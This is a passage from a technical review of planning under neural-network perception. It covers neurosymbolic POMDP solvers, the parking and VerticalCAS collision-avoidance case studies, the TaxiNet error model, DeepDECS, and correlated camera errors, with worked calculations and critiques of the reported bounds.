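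A particle belief gives probability zero to every state not on its list. If a car is really at 0.75 and that position is not on the list, the belief rules out the car's true state. The usual remedy is to use many particles and resample them regularly, which Yan and colleagues consider too much computation for NS-POMDPs. Without resampling, the list can also grow from three particles to 3,072 in ten steps if every move has two outcomes.

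A region-based belief spreads probability evenly within each of one or more polyhedra, which may overlap. For example, a car in a corridor might be equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. After "move", 80% of the probability lies evenly between 1.5 and 2.5, and 20% remains between 0.5 and 1.5. If the new percept is "short", the program removes everything beyond 2.2. This leaves 56% between 1.5 and 2.2 and 20% between 0.5 and 1.5, which become 74% and 26% after rescaling.

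This works only if an even spread of probability stays even after a move, or at least breaks into finitely many even pieces. Yan and colleagues prove that this holds if each deterministic move is piecewise differentiable and invertible and stretches or compresses space by a constant factor on each piece. A shift satisfies the condition, and so does the vertical motion of an aircraft at a fixed acceleration, which slants a region but preserves its volume. Squaring a position between 0 and 1 violates it, because this crowds the probability towards 0. The parking model would also violate it if blocked cars stopped at the wall, because a whole stretch of positions would collapse onto one point, so the model leaves a blocked car where it was.

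Every step takes more computation with regions than with particles. Computing averages requires the volumes of intersections, and the update requires the image of each polyhedron. A region also tends to overlap more pieces of the perception partition than a few particles do, so each update involves more backups, and the region-based runs usually took longer.

Computing the exact upper bound would require too many intersections, so Yan and colleagues use an approximation, which makes the guarantee weaker than it looks. The approximation compares beliefs only in the place where most regions of the current belief overlap, and the proof that it is large enough requires the current belief to be denser there than the mixture of stored beliefs. The algorithm as printed does not check this condition. For example, if the current belief is uniform over an interval and the only stored belief is uniform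 over its left half, with value $y$, then all the stored probability lies inside the interval, so the approximation adds nothing and returns $y$. The exact bound would add half of $U-L$. If the right half of the interval is much more valuable than the left, $y$ can be below the true value, and the algorithm might stop too early. The lower bound does not depend on this step, so the policy's minimum expected reward still holds, but the claim that no other policy is much better may be false.

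### Solvers that need a finite model

SARSOP, one of the fastest point-based solvers, works only on POMDPs with finitely many states. It uses its own pair of bounds to sample beliefs that a near-optimal policy would reach, and it backs up at some of them. It discards any alpha-vector (the finite list that corresponds to an alpha-function) that others dominate near the sampled beliefs. According to Yan and colleagues, this aggressive pruning makes SARSOP more efficient but removes its convergence guarantee.

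To use SARSOP on an NS-POMDP, a modeller can start from a particle-based belief and list every state the particles can reach within a fixed number of steps. The corridor car, starting at 0.7 or 1.5, can reach only seven positions. The list would be infinite if the initial belief were a region. Even with particles, it can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and if the modeller stops too soon, the list may leave out states with large rewards or penalties.

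The result also has no value for a state that is not on the list. In their comparison, Yan and colleagues gave such a state the value of the nearest listed one. This value can be wrong near a boundary of the network. For the plan computed above, the listed position nearest to 1.15 is 1.5, which has a value of 37.12, but the plan's value from 1.15 is 16.64. NS-HSVI gives the correct value because its backup covers the whole region. SARSOP was faster in the parking example, where it had no polyhedra to handle.

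In a finite model, an alpha-vector has one entry per state, so a backup takes too much computation when there are too many states. *Neural Value Iteration* (You, Çakır et al., 2025) instead represents the value function with a finite set of neural networks, and reports near-optimal solutions for POMDPs that existing offline solvers cannot handle. However, a trained network can overestimate the value of a plan, so replacing NS-HSVI's polyhedral alpha-functions with networks would invalidate its lower bound unless the networks' error had a known limit.

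### An opponent who sees everything

A pedestrian's behaviour near a crossing does not follow a fixed probability distribution. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) covers the worst case by adding an opponent to the model. The first player perceives the world only through a neural classifier and tries to maximise a reward. The opponent knows the full state, including the first player's percept, and tries to minimise that reward. Both act at the same time. Giving the opponent full information is pessimistic, but it simplifies the problem because the opponent can work out the first player's belief, so neither player has to reason about beliefs about beliefs.

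A backup now has to solve a small game. The first player may need to randomise, since a pursuer who always goes left never catches an evader who always goes right. Let $u(a_1)$ be the probability of the first player's action $a_1$, and let $\alpha^{a_1,s_1'}$ be the alpha-function for what follows if the player then finds itself in agent state $s_1'$. The value at state $s$ is

$$f(s) = \min_{a_2} \sum_{a_1} u(a_1)\Big[ r(s,a_1,a_2) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \delta(s,a_1,a_2)(s')\;\alpha^{a_1,s_1'}(s') \Big].$$

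The minimum applies to each state separately because the opponent knows the state before choosing $a_2$. A linear program finds the probabilities and follow-up functions that maximize the average of $f$ over the belief. Since $f$ is again piecewise constant, the lower bound keeps its form. However, the follow-up functions can now be weighted mixtures of stored ones.

The upper bound still consists of belief–value pairs plus a penalty for the mismatch. The convergence proof requires this penalty to vary continuously with the belief, so Yan and colleagues use $K$ itself for particle-based beliefs. The search for the next belief needs more changes, because the first player does not see the opponent's action and its belief after a step depends on how it assumes the opponent behaves. The algorithm takes the first player's choice from the game under the upper bound and the opponent's from the game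 under the lower bound, so each player acts on an optimistic estimate of its own prospects.

The convergence theorem again guarantees that the bounds at the initial belief come within $\varepsilon$ of each other. It applies only to games that have a value, meaning that it makes no difference which player commits to a strategy first. Games with uncountably many states may not have a value, but Yan and colleagues assume that theirs do.

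They tested the method on two small games. In one, a pursuer hunts an evader and uses a network to identify its own cell in a 3 × 3 grid. With a poorly trained network, the pursuer repeatedly misjudged its cell and took wrong turns. The evader exploited this, and the pursuer did considerably worse than with a more precise network. Modelling the network's errors as random would understate this loss, because an opponent who knows the network can steer towards the places where it fails.

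In the other game, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing. The car's network takes two successive positions of the pedestrian relative to the car and classifies the pedestrian as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross. Yan and colleagues trained it on PIE, a public set of traffic videos. In many cases they found a strategy that avoided a crash, but in one case, where the network recognised the pedestrian's intention late, they could not find a strategy that was always safe. The model assumes that the network receives exact positions, so the result does not cover cases where a camera fails to detect the pedestrian.

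These bounds describe the value of the game, but each player also needs a way to choose actions. In *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2024) compute the actions during play by solving one linear program per player at each step. The first player keeps a belief and an alpha-function that records the reward already guaranteed from each state. At every step, this player's linear program has an extra constraint that the new choice must guarantee at least that much reward from each state in the belief.

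To update its belief, the first player has to assume some behaviour for the opponent. It assumes that the opponent picks actions uniformly at random, which is surely wrong. But the guarantee does not depend on the weights in the belief, because the constraint applies to every state separately. It requires only that the true state has a positive weight, and the uniform assumption ensures this by never ruling out an action. As a result, the belief contains many states and the linear program is large. The opponent tracks an estimate of the first player's belief and uses the upper bound. Yan and colleagues prove that each strategy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the game's value from the initial belief, whatever the other side does.

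Their test was another pursuit on a 3 × 3 grid, with a reward of 100 for a capture, a discount factor of 0.7 and a time limit of two hours. The offline bounds at the initial belief were 5.07 and 6.07, a gap of about a fifth of the lower bound. The probability of a capture is hard to infer from these values, because a certain capture after eight steps would be worth 100 × 0.7⁸ = 5.8, about the same as a 12% chance of a capture after two steps. Yan and colleagues claim only that the pursuer can eventually catch the evader with positive probability.

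## What did the parking and collision-avoidance case studies show?

Yan and colleagues tested NS-HSVI, their algorithm that computes lower and upper bounds, on the parking car and on an aircraft using VerticalCAS. Each run produced a policy within an hour. The plotted paths avoided collisions except in one parking run, where the penalty for hitting an obstacle was too low. The bounds are harder to interpret as evidence of safety, particularly for the aircraft.

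### Parking around an obstacle

The car in these runs has one parking spot instead of two, and in most runs its moves always go straight. It earns 1,000 for every step in the spot. With a discount factor of 0.8, parking after $n$ steps is therefore worth $5{,}000 \times 0.8^n$. An obstacle fills the cell between 1 and 2 in both directions, and every step inside it costs a penalty. (The first version of the paper (2023) gave the reward for the car's true position, not for its percept.)

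The car's starting position is unknown, with three equally likely possibilities. With a penalty of 1,000, the policy drives up from all three, and the car may hit the obstacle. With a penalty of 5,000, the policy first chooses "left". The car moves from one of the positions but stays still at the other two, where the move would take it outside the square. All three paths then avoid the obstacle. The extra step is presumably worthwhile because it leaves every possible position to the left of the obstacle, where driving up is safe.

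A simplified calculation reproduces this choice. Suppose one of the three positions is directly below the obstacle, so driving up at once causes a collision with probability 1/3. Suppose also that the car parks after four steps if it drives up immediately and after five if it goes left first. The delay then costs 2,048 − 1,638.4 = 409.6. The expected cost of the collision, discounted by one step, is

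$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.8 \times 1{,}000 = 267 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.8 \times 5{,}000 = 1{,}333.$$

The car accepts the risk at the lower penalty and takes the detour at the higher one. It would switch at a penalty of 1,536.

However, a penalty of 5,000 does not make the car safe in general. If the chance of hitting the obstacle were 10% instead of a third, the expected loss would be 400, and the best policy would drive up again. With a penalty, the risk the car accepts depends on how much time it can save. A safety constraint would instead limit the probability of a collision, whatever the reward for parking.

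A collision also has little effect on the total reward because the car receives the penalty, drives on through the obstacle and still parks. If a collision ended the run, the car in the example would also lose the 2,048 for parking. The expected loss from driving up would rise to 949, and the detour would be better even with a penalty of 1,000.

### Sizes and times

The table shows the parking runs. The last two columns give the total number of polygons in the alpha-functions (which store the value of each plan) and the lower bound on the expected reward.

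| Version | Initial belief | Time (s) | Polygons | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, no obstacle | 3 points | 33 | 80,494 | 2,389.33 |
| | 5 points | 36 | 42,224 | 2,048.00 |
| | 1 region | 99 | 36,467 | 2,048.00 |
| 4 × 4, one obstacle | 3 points | 46 | 99,513 | 2,218.67 |
| | 3 points | 88 | 91,808 | 1,554.38 |
| | 5 points | 42 | 47,719 | 2,048.00 |
| | 1 region | 80 | 35,751 | 2,048.00 |
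| 8 × 8, four obstacles | 3 points | 1,820 | 1,410,799 | 343.60 |
| | 5 points | 1,337 | 547,753 | 343.60 |
| | 1 region | 2,075 | 550,685 | 343.60 |

One of the two three-point runs with an obstacle uses the random diagonal moves from the original example. Yan and colleagues note that these moves can help the car because they sometimes save a step. At the higher penalty, the diagonal moves raised the expected reward slightly.

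Most of the values are easy to interpret. The car earns exactly 2,048 by parking after four steps, and 2,389.33 is the average for a car that needs three steps from two of its possible positions and four from the third. From the five-point and region-based beliefs, the value is 2,048 with or without the obstacle, so avoiding the obstacle does not lower the value in those cases.

The larger square has 64 percepts and a network with 15 ReLUs. The value of 343.60 corresponds to parking after 12 steps without hitting anything. The plotted paths also avoid all four obstacles, although the penalty in this run is only 1,000. Whether a low penalty leads to a collision therefore depends on the start and the available detours, so one safe run is weak evidence that another will be safe.

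The larger square has four times the area, but its runs took about 20 to 40 times as long as the corresponding runs on the small square with an obstacle. Run time also grows with the discount factor, which is a drawback for safety analysis because distant collisions carry little weight unless the factor is close to 1.

### Disturbed positions and SARSOP

Yan and colleagues tested how a slightly wrong initial belief affects the values. After the computation had finished, they moved the particles by various distances, looked up the lower bound for the new positions, and averaged it over 100 samples. They did the same with values computed from a region that covered the original particles. The region-based values were at least as high in every case.

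This favours regions, but their updates are slower. The comparison also uses guaranteed values, not the rewards that cars received. A particle-based policy might do better from a shifted position than its lower bound indicates.

The comparison with SARSOP used the small square without an obstacle. Yan and colleagues built one finite model from the positions reachable in four moves and another from those reachable in six. Six moves are enough to get from any cell to any other, because opposite corners are three columns and three rows apart. The four-move model left out some positions, and its values were considerably worse.

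After small shifts, the particle-based version of NS-HSVI gave values at least as high as SARSOP's. The paper's introduction makes a stronger claim, that the method "consistently yields tighter lower bound values". The experiment supports that claim only for small shifts on one problem with no obstacles. An obstacle would have been a harder test, because a car shifted across the obstacle's edge should have a very different value from its nearest neighbour in the finite model.

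### The VerticalCAS model

The aircraft model has three environment variables:

- $h$, the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, from −2,000 to 2,000 ft,
- $v_O$, the ownship's climb rate, from −50 to 50 ft/s,
- $t$, the time until horizontal separation is lost, from 0 to 20 s.

The intruder's climb rate is fixed at 30 ft/s, or 1,800 ft/min. An agent state combines the previous advisory, one of four trust levels and the current advisory, which gives 9 × 4 × 9 = 324 agent states.

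Trust measures how far the ownship has followed its advisories. If the chosen acceleration complies with the current advisory, trust rises by one level, up to a maximum of 4. If not, trust falls by one level, down to a minimum of 1, with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays the same. In their earlier two-pilot game, Yan and colleagues made the increase random as well.

Suppose the intruder is 60 ft above the ownship, the ownship is climbing at 20 ft/s, and six seconds remain. The current advisory is "descend at least 1,500 ft/min", trust is at level 2, and the ownship accelerates at −11.7 ft/s². One second later,

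$$h' = 60 - (20 - 30) - \tfrac{1}{2}(-11.7) = 75.85, \qquad v_O' = 20 - 11.7 = 8.3, \qquad t' = 5.$$

The acceleration of −11.7 is stronger than the three listed for this advisory (−9.33 to −7.33), so it counts as non-compliant. Trust either falls to 1 or stays at 2, with equal probability. The network for "descend at least 1,500 ft/min" then takes the new values of $h$, $v_O$ and $t$ and produces the next advisory.

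The only reward is a penalty of 1,000 for each step in which $t$ is between 0 and 1 and the aircraft are within 100 ft vertically. Trust does not affect this penalty, the motion, the networks or the available actions. Removing it would reduce the number of agent states from 324 to 81 without changing the best achievable value. Trust's only use in the experiment is to measure compliance.

### Results

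Yan and colleagues solved a three-action version and the full 15-action version, using a discount factor of 0.75 and a stated accuracy of 0.1.

| Actions | Initial belief | Time (s) | Polyhedra | Lower bound | Upper bound | Advisories followed | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 points | 228 | 154,009 | −1.2281 | 0 | – | – |
| 3 | 5 points | 476 | 278,447 | −1.2398 | 0 | – | – |
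| 3 | 6 points | 1,467 | 868,257 | −0.2498 | 0 | – | – |
| 3 | 1 region | 995 | 22,919 | −0.0715 | 0 | – | – |
| 15 | 4 points | 184 | 32,387 | −0.6718 | 0 | 33% | 1.3 |
| 15 | 5 points | 358 | 30,003 | −0.9874 | 0 | 0% | 1.0 |
| 15 | 6 points | 127 | 19,218 | −1.0789 | 0 | 33% | 1.3 |
| 15 | 1 region | 2,419 | 21,102 | −0.6133 | 0 | 0% | 1.0 |

The particle-based runs with 15 actions were faster because their encounters started with fewer seconds left. Comparing the two halves of the table therefore does not isolate the effect of a larger set of actions.

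The algorithm starts with an upper bound of 0 because no reward in this model is positive. Only the lower bound improves during the computation, so the gap between the bounds equals the lower bound's absolute value.

In seven of the eight runs, this gap exceeds the stated accuracy, by a factor of up to 12. Under the convergence theorem, the algorithm stops only when the gap is at most the requested accuracy, so the stated accuracy and the results cannot both be right if the bounds refer to the end of each run. The paper's August 2024 revision still gives both without explaining the difference. Several parking runs have the same problem, with a gap of up to 0.013 for a stated accuracy of 0.001. If the algorithm stopped early, the bounds are still valid, but they guarantee only that the aircraft policies are within about 1.2 of the best value, not within 0.1.

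Extracting a policy from the stored functions and applying it took between 13 and 401 seconds in the aircraft runs. Some of this time was probably spent reading the functions, which would only need to be done once. Even so, the prototype is far too slow to make a decision every second during an encounter that lasts at most 20 seconds.

### Why the policies rarely followed the advisories

The policies with 15 actions followed the advisories between 0% and 33% of the time. Yan and colleagues argue that this does not reflect badly on the advisories, because each one lists only three of the 15 accelerations and many different plans avoid the collision equally well. In many cases the ownship first descended faster than advised and later descended less or not at all. In all the policies they examined, the ownship descended to get away from the climbing intruder.

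The numbers fit this explanation. An ownship that chose at random would follow the advisory in 3 of 15 cases, or 20% of the time, and the average of the four reported figures is about 17%. The figures also seem to come from very short encounters, so the difference between 0% and 33% may be a single decision. An average trust of 1.0 means trust started at its lowest level and never rose. One compliant decision out of three would give the 33% and, if it came late in the run, the average trust of 1.3.

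Stronger accelerations were also seldom necessary. Suppose both aircraft climb at the same rate and three seconds remain, so the ownship has two seconds before the penalty can apply. The strongest acceleration listed for "descend at least 1,500 ft/min" adds 18.7 ft of separation, and the strongest in the whole model adds 23.4 ft. The choice between them affects whether the aircraft collide only if the intruder starts between about 77 and 81 ft above the ownship.

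The low ratios are thus weak evidence against the advisories and no evidence for them. Testing whether the advisories are good enough would require solving the same encounters with only the compliant accelerations available. It would also help to add a small bonus for compliance, so that the policy ignored an advisory only when it had a reason to. A bonus of 1 per step could add at most 4 to the value of a plan, while a collision from one of four equally likely starting states lowers that value by at least 79 if five seconds remain. The solver would have to be accurate enough for the bonus to affect its result.

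### What a lower bound of −1.23 rules out

The collision risk that a lower bound of −1.23 allows depends on the discounted penalty for a collision. A penalty 20 steps ahead has a weight of only 0.003.

The cost also depends on what happens when time runs out. If a transition would take the state outside its permitted range, the state stays as it is. At $t = 0$ the next value would be −1, so the encounter stops there for good, and an ownship within 100 ft of the intruder pays the penalty at every later step. If the encounter starts $T$ seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, with $T$ a whole number, there are three kinds of collision:

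| Within 100 ft at | Discounted cost |
|---|---|
| $t=1$ only | $1{,}000 \times 0.75^{T-1}$ |
| $t=0$ only | $3{,}000 \times 0.75^{T-1}$ |
| both times | $4{,}000 \times 0.75^{T-1}$ |

The recurring penalty makes most collisions three or four times as expensive as a single penalty, but an ownship that escapes between the last two steps pays only once. A bound on the probability has to allow for this cheapest case:

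$$\Pr(\text{collision}) \le \frac{1.23}{1{,}000 \times 0.75^{T-1}}.$$

| Starting time | Cost of the cheapest collision | Highest collision probability left open |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 563 | 0.2% |
| 5 s | 316 | 0.4% |
| 10 s | 75 | 1.6% |
| 15 s | 18 | 6.9% |
| 20 s | 4.2 | 29% |

With 20 seconds to go, a policy that was certain to collide could still have a value of −4.2. The same lower bound can therefore be strong evidence of safety or almost none, depending on the starting time, which the results table does not list. Yan and colleagues describe their initial beliefs as reasonably close to the collision zone, which suggests that the upper rows are more relevant.

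The particle-based beliefs support a stronger conclusion. The aircraft's motion is not random, so each starting state leads to a single outcome if the policy ignores the random trust level. With four equally likely starting states, the probability of a collision must then be 0, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Even 25% would violate the bound for every starting time up to 19 seconds, so the policy never incurs a penalty from those starts. For a start at five seconds, this holds even if the policy reacts to trust, because at most four 50/50 draws of the trust level matter, and they cannot reduce a non-zero collision probability below 1/64, or 1.6%.

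The negative values then probably come from the algorithm rather than from a risk of collision. The lower bound starts at −4,000, the value of incurring the penalty at every step forever, and each backup along a path without penalties multiplies it by 0.75. After 38 such backups, the bound is $-4{,}000 \times 0.75^{38} = -0.0715$, the value reported for the region-based run with three actions. More computation would bring the bound closer to zero but would not change the aircraft's risk of collision.

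### Why the paths need a separate check

Even a value of exactly 0 would not prove that the ownship avoids the intruder, because the rule for leaving the permitted range has a loophole. As printed, the rule applies to the whole state, including the time.

Suppose the ownship is climbing at 30 ft/s with five seconds left, and the intruder is 50 ft above it. If the ownship accelerates upwards at 11.7 ft/s², its climb rate rises to 41.7 ft/s and four seconds remain. Accelerating at 11.7 ft/s² again would raise its climb rate to 53.4 ft/s, above the limit of 50, so the state stays the same, with four seconds left. The ownship can repeat this forever, so the encounter never ends and the penalty never applies. This policy is perfect in the model, although a real aircraft flying this way would be heading for a collision.

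The published policies do not seem to use this trick. Yan and colleagues plotted the paths from the four starting states of one particle-based belief. Where the ownship would otherwise have reached the collision zone, it changes course and "narrowly" escapes. For those starting states, these paths are better evidence of safety than the value bound, since anyone can check that time runs down to zero and that the separation is more than 100 ft. Because the motion is deterministic, following each of the four states to the end proves that it is safe within the model.

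Yan and colleagues draw the same distinction in their conclusions, where they describe first computing a policy and then showing that it avoids the unsafe states. The second step has to cover every state that matters, but four paths cover only four states. For a region-based belief, a program could instead move the whole polyhedron forward second by second and check that no part of it enters the collision zone.

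### From the model to a real encounter

This reward treats a separation of 101 ft the same as one of 500 ft, so it naturally leads to narrow escapes, which leave little room for error. If the ownship is on course to pass 101 ft below an intruder expected to climb at 30 ft/s, but the intruder climbs at only 25 ft/s for four seconds, the separation will be 81 ft. That is a near mid-air collision if the aircraft are also close horizontally.

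A slow pilot would have a larger effect. With five seconds left, the strongest acceleration gains 94 ft of separation before the penalty can apply. If the pilot takes three seconds to react, as in some of the earlier safety proofs, only one second remains and the gain is 6 ft. An intruder that starts 50 ft away would still be within 100 ft.

The model also stops when horizontal separation is lost, which is when the danger begins in a real encounter. Two aircraft flying directly towards each other at a combined speed of 500 ft/s stay within 500 ft horizontally for two seconds. If one overtakes the other by flying 100 ft/s faster, they stay that close for ten seconds, and either may change its climb rate in that time.

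## How are the errors of a camera-based network put into the model?

The networks in the parking and VerticalCAS studies take a few exact numbers as input, such as a position or a climb rate. TaxiNet takes a colour picture of 360 × 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. More computing power would not be enough to extend the preimage method to such a network, because working backwards from a label would at best give the set of pictures that receive it, and no exact formula links these pictures to the aircraft's position. Geometric models of cameras and laser scanners exist, but Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that they miss effects such as reflected laser beams.

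Researchers therefore split the control loop into two parts. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) separates the controller and the vehicle's motion, which established model checkers can analyze, from the camera and the network. The simplest model of the camera and the network is a confusion matrix.

### TaxiNet as a table of error rates

TaxiNet is a camera-based network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. The network outputs the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and its heading error in degrees. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses the whole control loop using 11,108 labelled pictures. It divides the distance into five classes (far left, left, centre, right and far right) and the heading into three (left,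 straight and right), which gives 15 states. The aircraft fails if it is more than 8 m from the centreline, which puts it off the taxiway, or if its heading error is more than 35 degrees.

Their confusion matrix for the heading is small enough to show in full:

| True heading | Labelled straight | Labelled left | Labelled right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
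| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the emission probabilities. If $C[s,o]$ is the number of pictures with true class $s$ and label $o$, then

$$Z(o \mid s) = \frac{C[s,o]}{\sum_{o'} C[s,o']}.$$

An aircraft heading straight therefore gets the label "left" with probability 2,139/7,035 = 0.304. TaxiNet recognises a left heading 95.7% of the time but a right heading only 51.6% of the time, a difference that Păsăreanu and colleagues think may be due to the camera's position. A second matrix covers the distance. The network recognises the centre class in 84% of cases and the far-left class in only 25%, although it placed none of the 398 far-left pictures on the right.

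The controller chooses whether to go straight, turn left or turn right based only on the latest two labels. If the aircraft seems centred, the controller corrects the heading. If the aircraft seems to be left of the centreline, the controller turns right unless the aircraft already seems to be heading right. It does the reverse if the aircraft seems to be right of the centreline.

Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline and is heading straight. It turns right by mistake if the labels are "centre" and "heading left", or if they are "left of centre" and either "straight" or "heading left". The model treats errors in distance and heading as independent, so the probability is

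$$0.842 \times 0.304 + 0.010 \times (0.675 + 0.304) = 0.266.$$

The aircraft is now in the right class and heading right. Another right turn counts as a heading failure, and the labels that cause that turn have a combined probability of 0.037. The chance of a heading failure within two moves is therefore 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. The mirror-image path on the left adds almost nothing, because TaxiNet rarely misses a left heading.

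PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, adds up all such paths in a fraction of a second. Păsăreanu and colleagues present the results as graphs. Multiplying out their published probabilities for three moves gives these values, with and without a run-time guard that discards suspicious pictures:

| Failure within three moves | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft leaves the taxiway | 0.9% | 0.4% |
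| Heading off by more than 35 degrees | 1.7% | 0.8% |

These numbers are poor forecasts for a real aircraft. In the model, a single wrong label can move the aircraft by a whole distance class, but a real aircraft would probably process many pictures while drifting that far. Failures in the model are also permanent and possible from every state, so a failure is certain on a long enough taxi. The numbers are more useful for comparisons, such as testing whether a guard helps or choosing which pictures to add to the training data.

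### Discarding or sorting unreliable predictions

The guard consists of rules about the values of individual neurons inside TaxiNet. Păsăreanu and colleagues derived them from a separate set of 5,554 pictures by looking for neuron values that occurred only when the network was wrong by more than 1 m or 5 degrees. If a new picture matches a rule, the system discards it and takes another. After ten discarded pictures in a row, it aborts.

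The rules discarded 17.9% of the 11,108 pictures. Accuracy on the rest rose modestly, from 70% to 76% for the heading and from 62% to 66% for the distance. The rules also cut one of the most dangerous errors, labelling a right heading "left", from 10.7% to 4.8%. Some results got worse. For instance, the share of cases in which TaxiNet recognised the distance class "right" fell from 65.8% to 62.8%.

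*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a method that keeps every prediction because a discarded picture would still contain some information. DeepDECS uses quick checks to sort the predictions by reliability. A prediction passes the confidence check if the network's recalibrated confidence is at least 0.8, and the robustness check if no small change to the input would change the label. Each combination of results gets its own confusion matrix, so a controller can react differently to the same label depending on the check results.

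One of their examples is a robot that has to avoid another moving agent. A network labels each situation as "collision" or "clear". With only the confidence check, the counts were:

| True situation | Check | Labelled "collision" | Labelled "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | passed | 2,302 | 180 |
| Collision course | failed | 2,786 | 353 |
| No collision course | passed | 1,266 | 25,095 |
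| No collision course | failed | 8,447 | 8,571 |

The robot's model assumes that a nearby agent is on a collision course 25% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the risk of a collision after the label "clear" is then 3.9% if the robot ignores the check, 1.8% if the prediction passed the check and 9.6% if the prediction failed the check. A robot that moves only after a "clear" that passed the check more than halves its risk. But if the other agent stays nearby and each look is independent, the robot has to look 2.3 times on average before moving, instead of 1.7.

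(The worked example in the paper divides each count by the number of inputs with the same true class *and* check result. The paper's general formula divides by all inputs of the true class. The model needs the general formula, because otherwise the probabilities for each class would add up to two.)

DeepDECS then searches for controllers that meet fixed requirements, such as a 90% chance of a collision-free journey, and offer the best trade-offs between safety and travel time. In a second application, a network estimates a driver's attentiveness from eye movements, heart rate and vehicle data, and the controller chooses which alerts to give. Calinescu and colleagues compared their controllers with naive ones designed as if every label were correct. For the driver alerts, none of the naive controllers was expected to meet both requirements, and their actual results differed from the predictions.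 Adding one check brought the trade-offs much closer to those possible with perfect perception, but adding a second made little further difference.

Calinescu and colleagues prove that an extra check never makes the best available controller worse, because the controller can ignore the check. This holds if the probabilities are exact. In practice, each check doubles the number of matrices but the test set stays the same size, so each matrix is estimated from fewer inputs. If a group of 100 inputs contains no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%.

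Neither of these networks takes camera images as input, so the TaxiNet study is better evidence about cameras, even though its controller is fixed. A follow-up, *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025), computes a new controller whenever the network changes.

### Using the classifier's probabilities

A DeepDECS controller reacts to the latest label and check results and does not keep a belief. Calinescu and colleagues considered a POMDP but rejected it because the available tools could not handle several requirements at once. Schäfers and colleagues do keep a belief, and they update it without a confusion matrix. In the standard belief update, they replace the emission probability $Z(x \mid s)$ with $f(s \mid x)$, the probability that their classifier gives to state $s$ for picture $x$. Bayes' rule gives $Z(x \mid s) = f(s \mid x)\Pr(x)/\Pr(s)$. When the belief is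 normalized, $\Pr(x)$ cancels out, and so does $\Pr(s)$, because Schäfers and colleagues assume that it is the same for every state.

That assumption suits a classifier trained on equally many pictures of each state. The TaxiNet test set has 7,035 pictures with a straight heading and 2,101 with a left heading. A classifier trained on a similar mix would assign "straight" a probability of 77% even for a picture that fits both headings equally well. The update would then count this imbalance as new evidence at every step. Dividing $f$ by the class frequencies would correct this.

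A classifier's output can also be uncertain, so Schäfers and colleagues compute an uncertainty score $u$ for each picture and use it to correct the probabilities in one of two ways. For example, a car's classifier might give "green light" a probability of 0.9, with $u = 0.3$ and red as the only alternative. The threshold method ignores any picture whose score is above a limit, such as 0.1, and treats both colours as equally likely, so 0.9 becomes 0.5. The weighted method averages 0.5 and 0.9, using $u$ as the weight on 0.5, which gives 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.78.

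The approach was tested in simulations with real photographs. At a crossing with a traffic light, the uncorrected method scored −3.57, compared with −3.32 for perfect perception and −15.4 for a planner that ignored the photographs. On a grid whose squares showed different flowers, the uncorrected method scored 56.6, compared with 57.8 for perfect perception and 24.3 for the planner that ignored the photographs. A planner that formed its belief from the current photograph alone scored 45.1 on the flower grid, where the classifier was weakest, but did slightly better than the full method at the crossing.

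With noisy pictures, the method performed well except at the crossing, where the classifier was often confident and wrong. An uncertainty score can't detect such errors. The corrections slightly lowered the score at the crossing when the pictures were clean, and the uncorrected method did best on the flower grid even with noise. These results are all averages over simulated runs. A POMDP solver's guarantees carry over only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate, which nobody can check for every possible picture.

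### Do errors come one at a time?

TaxiNet's Markov chain, DeepDECS and the belief update all treat successive pictures as independent, given the state. Under this assumption, a network that is wrong on 5% of pictures has a probability of 0.05³ = 0.000125 of making three errors in a row. If the errors always occur together, the probability can reach 0.05, which is 400 times as high.

Real cameras probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose glare affects 10% of taxi runs and causes an error rate of 41%, while the rate is 1% on all other runs. The average is still 5%, but the probability of three successive errors is

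$$0.1 \times 0.41^3 + 0.9 \times 0.01^3 = 0.0069,$$

or 55 times the value for independent errors. A confusion matrix contains only the averages, so it would be the same in all three cases.

Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that test pictures are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and they report no measurement of how errors follow one another during a taxi run. Their guard also depends on this assumption. If each picture is drawn independently, the chance of discarding ten in a row is 0.179¹⁰, about 3 in 100 million. But if glare causes the system to discard one picture, the same glare will probably affect the next nine.

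The bright and dark pictures from Watson and colleagues suggest that light is such a shared cause for TaxiNet. For an aircraft on the centreline with a straight heading, the network gave the correct label to 964 bright pictures and one particular wrong heading to 44. It gave the correct label to 499 dark pictures and that same wrong heading to 621. Counting only these two labels, the error rates are 4.4% for bright pictures and 55.4% for dark ones. If half of all taxi runs are in the dark, the chance of three such errors in a row is 8.5%, but a model with a single average rate gives 2.7%.

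Dividing positions into classes can also cause repeated errors. A small estimation error can give an aircraft near the boundary between "centre" and "right" the wrong label, and the network will tend to repeat that label until the aircraft moves.

Watson and colleagues deal with light by building a separate Markov chain for each scenario. Let the vector $x$ contain the probabilities of the states at the start of a scenario. For scenario $i$, the vector $b_i$ contains the probability of a failure from each state, and the matrix $A_i$ the probabilities of moving between states without one. They look for a limit $\epsilon$ such that, whenever

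$$x \cdot b_i \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every scenario } i,$$

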